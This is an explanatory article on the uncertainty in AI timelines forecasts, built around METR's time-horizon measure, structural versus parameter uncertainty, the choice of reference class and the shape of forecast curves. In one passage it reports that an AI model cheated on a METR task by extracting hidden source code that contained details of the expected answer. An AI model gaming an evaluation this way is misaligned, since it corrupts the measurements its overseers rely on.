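# Structural and reference-class uncertainty in AI timelines forecasts

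## What an AI timelines forecast is made of

An AI timelines forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, but some forecasters choose a narrower target, such as AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. Forecasters' dates differ by decades. Part of the spread comes from parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in a forecaster's equations. Part of it comes from structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which causes the equations should include and how they should relate them. Forecasters also face reference-class uncertainty, which is doubt about which past cases to compare with the arrival of advanced AI.

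It helps to see these in a small forecast before meeting them in a large one.

### A simple forecast, taken apart

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour. To estimate the time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks (mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity), runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length.

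The hour in a one-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a one-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every one-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

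The forecast starts from a measured 50% horizon. *Inteligencia artificial* (Infobae, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in METR's original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, or about an hour.

The next component is a growth rate, which METR expresses as the horizon's doubling time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and about 40 minutes for o1, from December 2024. That tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings in 21 months, or a little over six months per doubling. Over the whole period since 2019, METR's researchers found a doubling about every seven months.

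The forecaster also needs a curve to carry the growth forward. METR's is an exponential, in which every doubling takes as long as the one before. Then there has to be a threshold, a level that counts as arrival. METR's researchers chose a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The date follows by arithmetic:

date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Going from 1 hour to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, that is 52 months from March 2025, or the middle of 2029. METR's own range, according to Infobae, ran from late 2028 to early 2031.

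Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Starting level | Doubling time | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 months | 167 hours | July 2029 |
| 2 hours | 7 months | 167 hours | December 2028 |
| 1 hour | 7 months | 2,000 hours (a working year) | August 2031 |
| 1 hour | 4 months | 167 hours | September 2027 |

An error of a factor of two in the starting level or the threshold moves the date by one doubling time, while an error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the entire wait in proportion. This is why one of the paper's main authors, in a later note for METR, cares much more about the slope of the trend than about any single model's score. But the starting level can also matter when measurements are imprecise. The same note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.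 The top of that interval is about eleven times the bottom, which shifts the forecast date by roughly two years at seven months per doubling.

The parameters of this forecast are the starting level, the doubling time and the threshold. Its structure is the set of assumptions built into the formula. The doubling time is constant, so growth can't speed up or slow down. Progress depends only on the date, with no terms for chips, money, researchers or AI systems that help build their successors. The formula also uses a score on METR's tasks as a stand-in for the ability people want to forecast.

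The forecast depends heavily on that last assumption. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs that take a person months involve other people. When METR's researchers applied their method to visual computer use, they found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. At the same growth rate, visual computer use would reach a given horizon three to four years after software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than the benchmark figures. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected early on to readers who took METR's trend line as a forecast of AGI within five years. The objection is right about the line itself, because a trend in horizons gives no AGI date without a claim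 about which horizon would amount to AGI, and METR's data do not supply one.

The parameters have changed a good deal since 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the best models now have a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but putting them in the formula leaves the one-month threshold only two doublings away and moves the date to the middle of 2027, two years earlier than before. This could be a correction to a parameter, or the fall in doubling time from seven months to under four could mean that it was never constant, which would put the exponential itself in doubt. The same update included work that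 calls for judgment, on which the models did worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### Medians, intervals and simulations

Most forecasters assign probabilities to a range of dates, and usually report a few points from that distribution. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which leaves a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or never.

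For example, one milestone in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the automated coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding work. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, put the 10th percentile for its arrival at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. His 80% interval therefore covers about 57 years, with five years before the median and more than fifty after it, so quoting only "2032" leaves out most of the forecast.

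Forecasters often produce such a spread by Monte Carlo simulation, running a model many times with randomly drawn parameter values. For example, a forecaster using the formula above might believe that the starting level in March 2025 was between 30 minutes and two hours and that the doubling time is between four and eight months (these ranges are only illustrative). A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the date, and repeats this ten thousand times. When the dates are sorted from earliest to latest, the 1,000th is the 10th percentile and the 5,000th is the median. With these ranges, no run can give a date before spring 2027 or after autumn 2030.

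All ten thousand runs use the same equation, so the spread in their results reflects only uncertainty about the numbers put into it. If a chip shortage stalls growth in 2027, none of the runs will include the stall.

Lifland adjusted for this by hand. With his parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved both later, mainly to account for possible mistakes and limitations he could not identify and for training data shortages that the model leaves out. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a more demanding coding milestone. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to correct. Adjusting this way is sensible, but the size of the adjustment rests on his judgment alone.

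Forecasters can also fix a date and predict the level of capability at that date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes such a forecast from January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Since recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40 (a 60% interval). Within weeks METR measured a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that she had been much too conservative. The 95% interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains her entire 60% interval. The working week that Faisal relays for November, if it means 40 hours, would equal her 80th percentile.

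### The inside view and the outside view

The reasoning so far is based on the details of AI progress. The standard illustration of another way to forecast involves a school textbook.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in the 1970s to design a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. All the estimates, including that of Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, fell between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Fox how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven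 years or taken more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average.

The team carried on anyway. It finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the textbook.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky used the term "inside view" for forecasting from the particulars of a case. Forecasters who take the outside view reason from how similar cases turned out. Those similar cases are the reference class, and the rate at which something happened among them is the base rate. Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case.

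The team's inside view is much like METR's trend line. The members knew how long two chapters had taken and how many were left, and they extrapolated. Kahneman gives two reasons why the forecast failed. The early chapters were easier than the later ones, so the team overestimated its future pace. The plan also did not allow for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that delayed the work for years.

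The story is weaker evidence for the outside view than its fame suggests. Fox drew his figures from memory, and Kahneman himself calls their accuracy in this case a fluke. Kahneman claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer should lie, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far off.

Choosing a reference class is the hard part. The choice was obvious for a curriculum team, but it is less clear for a new film. In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman asks whether the class should be the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre. He suggests using several classes and thinking harder if they disagree.

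The simplest forecast that the AI Futures Project discusses extrapolates revenue. Leading AI companies took in about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 trillion a year, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The obvious objection is that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. The group replies that AI might be an exception because it could in principle do everything. Both sides can accept the revenue figures but disagree about whether AI belongs with those earlier sectors, and better company accounts would not settle that.

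### The target also varies

Two forecasters can disagree because they are forecasting different things. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

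The gap is about seventy years, and it is hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey also showed gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. They also note that the question about occupations came after questions about four specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have changed how people thought about it.

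Even for the same milestone, forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Researchers asked for the year by which the all-tasks milestone would have a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by fixed years put that point 34 years away.

The target is thus a fourth source of disagreement, separate from parameters, structure and reference classes. Lifland's 2032 is for an automated coder and the survey's 2047 is for all tasks, so the two dates don't show that his model is more optimistic. Any comparison of models has to use the same milestone and the same way of asking about it.

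A forecast can go wrong in three ways. A parameter error is a wrong number in a sound equation, such as a doubling time of seven months when the true figure is four. A structural error is an equation that omits an important cause or gives the curve the wrong shape. A reference-class error is a comparison with the wrong past cases, such as using the time novelists take to write a novel to predict how long a team will take to write a school curriculum.

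## Why better parameter estimates do not fix a wrong model or a wrong reference class

Forecasters who want a more reliable date usually start by improving their parameter estimates, for example by measuring the time horizon on more tasks or narrowing the range for the doubling time. This helps by narrowing the spread of dates that their model produces, but it does little to reduce the chance that the model itself is wrong.

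### Uncertainty within and between models

Let T be the date on which AI reaches some milestone, and let M be the model that correctly describes progress towards it. The forecaster doesn't know which model that is, so she gives each of several candidates a probability. The law of total variance then splits her uncertainty about the date into two parts:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | M)] + Var(E[T | M])

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Var(T | M) is the variance of the date T if model M is right, so E[Var(T | M)] is the average of the models' own variances. Better parameter estimates reduce this within-model variance. E[T | M] is the mean date under model M, so Var(E[T | M]), the between-model variance, measures how far apart the models' mean dates are.

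An invented example shows how the two behave. Suppose the forecaster considers two models equally likely. One has a mean date of 2030, the other has a mean date of 2036, and each has a standard deviation of two years. The within-model variance is 2² = 4. The overall mean is 2033, three years from each model's own mean, so the between-model variance is 3² = 9 and the total is 13. Now suppose that careful measurement halves both standard deviations and leaves the two means where they were:

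| Each model's standard deviation | Within-model variance | Between-model variance | Total variance | Overall standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 | 9 | 13 | 3.6 years |
| 1 year | 1 | 9 | 10 | 3.2 years |
| 0 years | 0 | 9 | 9 | 3.0 years |

Halving the parameter uncertainty reduces the overall standard deviation by about five months. Even if every parameter were known exactly, the standard deviation would still be three years.

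The effect is starker for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the milestone arrives before 2033. If both models' distributions are bell-shaped, the 2030 model gives a 93% chance and the 2036 model gives 7%, so the forecaster, who weights the models equally, answers 50%. After the measurements improve, the models give 99.9% and 0.1%, and her answer is still 50%. Someone who had adopted only the 2030 model would have gone from 93% to 99.9% and thought the better measurements were well worth the effort.

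*A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance* (Dustin and Clarke, 2024) describes two ways in which between-model variance can disappear. The evidence can settle on one model, or all the models that retain weight can make the same prediction. The example ruled out the first by holding the weights at one half throughout. In practice, a measurement that narrows a doubling time may also fit one model better than the other, and then it reduces both within-model and between-model variance. But the evidence can only settle on the right model if that model is one of the candidates. Two timelines models can also fit the past equally well and diverge only later, so the data that would separate them may come too late to be useful.

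Variance is also an awkward measure for AI dates. Lifland's 90th percentile for the automated coder was 2085, and many forecasters leave some chance that a milestone never arrives. A few very late dates can dominate a forecast's variance, and a chance of "never" leaves it undefined. Comparing the models' probabilities for a fixed year, as in the 2033 example, is safer in these cases.

### Intervals that ignore the choice of model

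Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, writes a statistical model as a pair, M = (S, θ), where S is the structure and θ the parameters. He describes how analysts commonly search the data for the structure that looks best, then calculate their intervals as if they had known that structure from the start. The intervals account for uncertainty about θ but not about S, so they tend to be too narrow.

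Draper cites simulations in which Adams generated data with an outcome unrelated to any of the predictors, then applied 114 strategies for building a regression model. For each result, Adams calculated the p-value, the chance of getting a fit at least that good when there is no relation to find. Valid p-values would have averaged 0.5, but the average was below 0.01 for every strategy that used either of two standard methods for choosing predictors. The search had found an apparent relation in noise, and the p-values did not account for the search. An AI forecaster who tries several curves on a dozen data points and reports only the interval around the best one is doing something similar.

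Draper's main example is a forecast of the price of oil. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts, who ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Their report focused on one scenario, which they described as a plausible median case. Averaging the ten models in that scenario gives a price of about $39 for 1986, with 90% limits of roughly $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper quotes an estimate that governments and companies had invested some $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

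A single miss does not show much, and Draper himself says that it is unfair to blame forecasters for failing to see the future. He criticizes their uncertainty limits. These reflected the disagreement among ten models, which is more than most forecasts include, but all ten used the same assumptions about supply, demand and growth. One of the experts' other eleven scenarios was rather like what happened, but anyone who relied on the median case in effect gave it a probability of zero. Ten AI timelines models that all assumed steady growth in investment would have the same weakness, however much they disagreed about everything else.

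### How a wrong equation distorts its own parameters

An error in a model's structure affects its parameter estimates, so the variance formula understates the problem by adding structural uncertainty to parameter uncertainty as if the two were separate.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to represent this. They were working on computer simulations of physical systems, such as the spread of radioactive material after an accident at Tomsk. In a simplified form, their equation is:

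observation = model(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

Here x stands for the known conditions, θ for the parameters and noise for random measurement error. The discrepancy is the systematic gap that remains between the model and reality even with the best parameter values. For METR's trend line, x would be an AI model's release date, θ the starting level and doubling time, and the discrepancy any lasting departure of the time horizons from an exponential. Analysts who fit an ordinary trend line leave out the discrepancy, which amounts to assuming it is zero everywhere.

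Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) found that ignoring model discrepancy, the difference between a model and the real process, can make parameter estimates both biased and too confident. Their simple example is an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The analyst assumes that work = β × effort, where β is the machine's efficiency before any losses and has a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the share lost grows with effort. At an effort of 4, it delivers about 2.2 units of work instead of 2.6. The analyst doesn't know about the friction and fits a straight line.

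In O'Hagan's *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016), 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4 give an estimate for β of 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, the estimate is 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The extra data reduce the standard deviation but hardly move the estimate, so the true value goes from three standard deviations away to more than six. With unlimited data, the analyst would be certain of the wrong value, 0.565. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) gives almost the same figure, 0.5658, for the best-fitting value in this example.

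This happens because the straight-line model has no separate term for friction, so the fit absorbs its effect into β. The estimate therefore also depends on the range of efforts observed. With unlimited data, it would be 0.605 for efforts up to 2, 0.565 for efforts up to 4, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. When the estimate of a supposed constant changes with the range of the data, the equation is probably wrong. The pattern of the errors is another clue. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the gaps between the data and the fitted model vary smoothly instead of scattering at random.

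Adding a discrepancy term solves only part of the problem. When Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan included an unknown discrepancy curve in the analysis of the machine, the interval for β became much wider and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions became accurate within the range of the data but not far outside it, where the data carry no information about the discrepancy.

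For any value of β, some discrepancy curve makes up the difference exactly, so the observations alone can't separate β from the discrepancy. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes this as a widely recognised problem with Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach. Knowledge from outside the data can help. In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, assuming that the discrepancy cancels out at low efforts brings the estimate up to 0.628, and supplying the correct total for the discrepancy over the whole range gives exactly 0.65. But an analyst who knew that total would already know most of what was wrong with the model.

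AI timelines forecasters have a harder task than the analyst with the machine because they are always predicting outside the range of their data, since the event they care about hasn't happened. They also know less about what their equations leave out. An engineer can be confident that friction reduces output, but forecasters disagree about whether progress will be faster or slower than METR's trend, because shortages of chips or training data would slow growth and AI systems that help with AI research would speed it up.

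### More cases do not choose the reference class

The same thing happens with base rates. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that a research effort will reach an ambitious technical goal within ten years. She finds 400 past projects whose goals were about as ambitious, and 5% of them succeeded. She also finds 400 past projects that had about as much money behind them, and 20% of those succeeded. The effort she is interested in fits both descriptions. (These numbers are invented.)

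The standard error of a success rate p among n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1 percentage point for the 5% rate and 2 points for the 20% rate, so both estimates are fairly precise. If she collects a hundred times as many cases, the standard errors fall to about 0.1 and 0.2 points, but the gap between the classes is still 15 points. The extra cases make it even clearer that the two classes differ, but they don't help her decide which one her project resembles more.

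The same variance formula applies here, with the reference class in place of the model. If she gives the classes equal weight, each rate is 7.5 points from the average of 12.5%, so the between-class variance is about 56. The average within-class variance is only 2.6. The choice of class therefore accounts for about 96% of her current uncertainty about the success rate. If she used only the ambitious projects and collected a hundred times as many cases, her 95% interval would run from 4.8% to 5.2%. But if the well-funded projects were the better comparison, she would be very sure of a wrong number, like the analyst with the machine.

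Forecasters sometimes choose a reference class without noticing, because the choice is hidden inside a parameter. For example, to estimate the doubling time of the time horizon, a forecaster has to decide how far back the data should go, and therefore which past years are a good guide to the coming ones. A forecaster who starts in 2019 treats the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as comparable to the future, while one who starts in 2024 treats only the most recent systems that way.

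In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three starting points. The dates in this table apply each of them to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes in the same update, about five doublings short of a working month:

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon of one working month |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
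| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

METR's interval for the data since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both of the other estimates. That interval corresponds to dates from May 2027 to February 2028, a range of about nine months, while the choice of starting year moves the date by about seventeen months. A forecaster who used only that interval in a Monte Carlo simulation would leave out the uncertainty about the starting year, which is the larger of the two.

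METR calculates the interval by resampling the tasks, the groups of related tasks and the models' runs, so it shows how much the estimate might change with a different set of tasks but doesn't cover the choice of years. Comparing starting years is also an imperfect test, because the data from after 2024 are in all three datasets and the full series relies on older measurements for models from before 2023. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211 days, which does include the full series' figure of 196 days. Much of the change came from new estimates for individual models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Some of the disagreement between the starting years may therefore come from measurement, and better measurement could reduce it.

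The shrinking doubling time also looks much like the drifting estimate of β. A forecaster can change the reference class by dropping the older data, then project a constant doubling time of 89 days. Or she can keep all the data and change the structure, fitting a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. The same measurements might support either choice, but the forecasts grow further apart over time because the doubling time on the accelerating curve keeps falling below 89 days.

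### Whether structure is only a parameter that nobody has written down

That example suggests an objection to the distinction between structural and parameter uncertainty. If growth might be accelerating, the forecaster can add a parameter for the rate of acceleration and put a range on it. The forecaster could apparently do the same for any other structural question, so structural uncertainty would just be uncertainty about parameters not yet included in the model.

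Draper accepts that analysts can often divide the same model into structure and parameters in more than one way. He proposes deliberately turning structural assumptions into parameters, which he calls continuous model expansion. One of his examples concerns Darwin's measurements of the heights of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. Fisher had analysed them on the assumption that the errors followed a bell curve. Box and Tiao later replaced the bell curve with a family of symmetric curves, indexed by one extra parameter, that included the bell curve as a special case. They could then treat the shape as unknown and average over it instead of assuming a bell curve.

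In the timelines model behind AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, each doubling of the time horizon can take 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters first fixed this reduction at 10% and later used a distribution instead.

Treating the shape of the curve as a parameter lets one equation cover several shapes that would otherwise need separate models. A shortening of zero gives METR's exponential, and a negative shortening gives growth that slows down. A Monte Carlo simulation can then draw the shortening from a distribution, so the spread of dates includes uncertainty about the curve's shape. Disagreement between an exponential model and an accelerating one becomes within-model variance instead of between-model variance. Critics can also dispute a particular number without rejecting the model.

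Dustin and Clarke's mathematics partly supports the objection. The law of total variance holds whichever quantity the analyst splits on, so the same total variance can be divided in many ways. To that extent, the share counted as "structural" depends on the analyst's choice. But the total stays the same only for a fixed set of possibilities. Dustin and Clarke treat adding another level of uncertainty as creating a new model, which has its own total variance.

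The objection fails because a distribution over the shortening covers only curves on which each doubling time differs from the last by a constant percentage. No simulation run includes a stall in growth from a chip shortage, just as none did with the simpler formula. To include one, someone has to think of the chip supply and write an equation for it. A forecaster can turn any alternative she has listed into a parameter, but her intervals don't account for alternatives she hasn't listed.

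She can't avoid this by starting from a model so general that it leaves nothing out. Draper shows why with a series of ten yes-or-no outcomes. The usual assumption is that each outcome is independent and has the same chance of being a yes, which takes one parameter. A model with no assumptions needs a separate probability for each of the 1,024 possible series, and since these must add up to one, it has 1,023 free parameters. Ten observations are far too few to estimate them. Waiting for more data makes the problem worse, because each further outcome doubles the number of possible series but adds only one observation. Every usable model therefore rules out almost all the possible ways of assigning these probabilities in advance, on grounds that the data can't fully supply. Draper recommends starting from one plausible structure and expanding it in the directions that context or the data suggest.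 The AI 2027 forecasters did this for the shape of the curve.

The same applies to reference classes. A forecaster can put a weight on each class and treat the weights as parameters, but she can only weight the classes she has thought of.

In an essay for a prize competition, an analyst with a background in health economics estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1.6%. He kept the structure of his model fixed as a chain of steps that must all go wrong, and used survey answers to study the uncertainty about the probability of each step. A commenter objected that a model in which so many things have to go wrong will give low answers compared with a broader range of models, and that the headline claims were therefore misleading. The analyst agreed that he had not examined the structure and said he would narrow some of his wording, but he did not agree that other structures would necessarily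 raise the estimate for the specific kind of catastrophe the competition asked about.

In the companion essay, the analyst then changed the model's structure to include time, so that researchers might learn to make AI safe before a catastrophe, or an unrelated disaster might come first. With the probability of each step held at its survey average, the risk was 9.8% under the old structure and 6.7% under the new one. Part of the reduction came from other disasters, such as nuclear war, rather than from safer AI. The commenter had predicted a higher risk, but this result doesn't refute him, because he had in mind models with several separate routes to catastrophe and the analyst tested a different alternative.

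## How the shape of the curve changes the forecast date

A forecast based on METR's data depends on the shapes chosen for two curves. The success curve shows how an AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR uses it to estimate the model's time horizon. The trend shows how those horizons have grown from one release to the next, and forecasters extend it into the future. Changing the shape of the trend can move a forecast by years, compared with usually a few months for the success curve.

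### The success curve

METR fits a separate success curve for each AI model, using this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The same formula gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a steeper curve brings the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon.

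In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry examined how much this formula matters. Claude Opus 4.6 then had the longest measured horizon, about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon was a little over an hour. Those two figures imply a slope β of about 0.6. With that slope, the formula predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

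The formula fits failures on easy tasks poorly. It treats success on very short tasks as almost certain, but AI models occasionally fail them, and the fit can only account for those failures by making the whole curve shallower. Because there are no tasks beyond 30 hours to constrain the other end, a shallower curve crosses 50% later. Barry showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

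Barry then tried eleven alternatives. One gave every AI model the same slope. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures at trivial tasks. Others replaced the logistic formula with a curve from survival analysis, or used smoothing methods that assume no formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. Most other models showed less variation, because their horizons are further from the longest tasks in the set.

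Barry tested which curves best predict held-out data. METR's roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each AI model and each family, he fitted the curve without that model's attempts at that family, then checked how well it predicted them. He left out whole families because a near-duplicate of a single omitted task could have made its result too easy to predict. The logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best on both of his measures of error. Several others came close, including METR's standard version, which has a separate slope for each model. Estimating those separate slopes seems to add more noise than information.

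The note also explains a mistake in METR's fitting code, which until March 2026 included a penalty on steep slopes, a technique called regularisation. The penalty flattened every curve, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so the trend looked slightly steeper than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is only about a third of a doubling, and the horizon doubled about eight times in the two years after the start of 2024, so the effect on the doubling time is a few days.

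### Which tasks, and what counts as success

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the shape of the curve. METR's intervals, which come from resampling the tasks, often extend a factor of two in each direction, and most of his alternative curves gave horizons inside them. Using only the private tasks, which are about 85% of the set, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from excluding a handful of public machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. *How to game the METR plot* had made a similar complaint about METR's smaller, earlier task set, in which only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra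 successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

Task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR has no usable timing, a researcher estimates the length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. METR's figures for the longest tasks are probably too high, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though Barry can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

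METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let that amount vary with task length. In their fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Their two models scored better than the shared-slope logistic on all twelve held-out measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

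Task difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI ability improves steadily, the horizon will grow quickly over a range of lengths where difficulty rises little, then slow down again once difficulty rises faster. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in METR's data, but they see no reason why the relation between length and difficulty should stay the same beyond the longest current tasks. Difficulty could rise unusually slowly or unusually quickly with length there. A forecaster who extends the trend to a working month or a working year is assuming that the relation stays the same.

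In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. They differ because they come from different decisions about what counts as completing a task, so a better formula for the curve would not have resolved the disagreement.

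### A trend that accelerates

With the horizons in hand, a forecaster has to choose a trend. METR's exponential can be written as:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T₀)

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the doubling time and t is the time since the start. The AI 2027 forecasters gave this shape about a 40% probability, and about the same to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They described the superexponential curve in words, and titotal, a computational physicist, worked out its equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

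Let α be the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The first doubling takes T₀, the second takes T₀(1 − α), the third takes T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of this series:

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for n and substituting it into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ gives the horizon at time t:

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when α is 0.1), so the horizon goes to infinity as t approaches T₀/α and the expression in brackets falls to zero. AI 2027's central values were an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. After that, the equation gives no meaningful result. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

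With these values, the two curves reach various horizons after the following times:

| 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 13.0 | 58 months | 34 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | – | Never | 45 months |

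Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, while the other main forecaster on the project thought six weeks would be enough. That disagreement changes the forecast date by years on the exponential curve but only by months on the superexponential, where the horizon grows from one working month to ten working years in nine months.

The starting level also has little effect on the most likely date. When a reader of AI 2027 changed the starting horizon in the published simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. This is because, under the equation, a superexponential curve that starts at 15 nanoseconds still reaches a working month in just under 45 months, even though it needs 45 doublings instead of nine.

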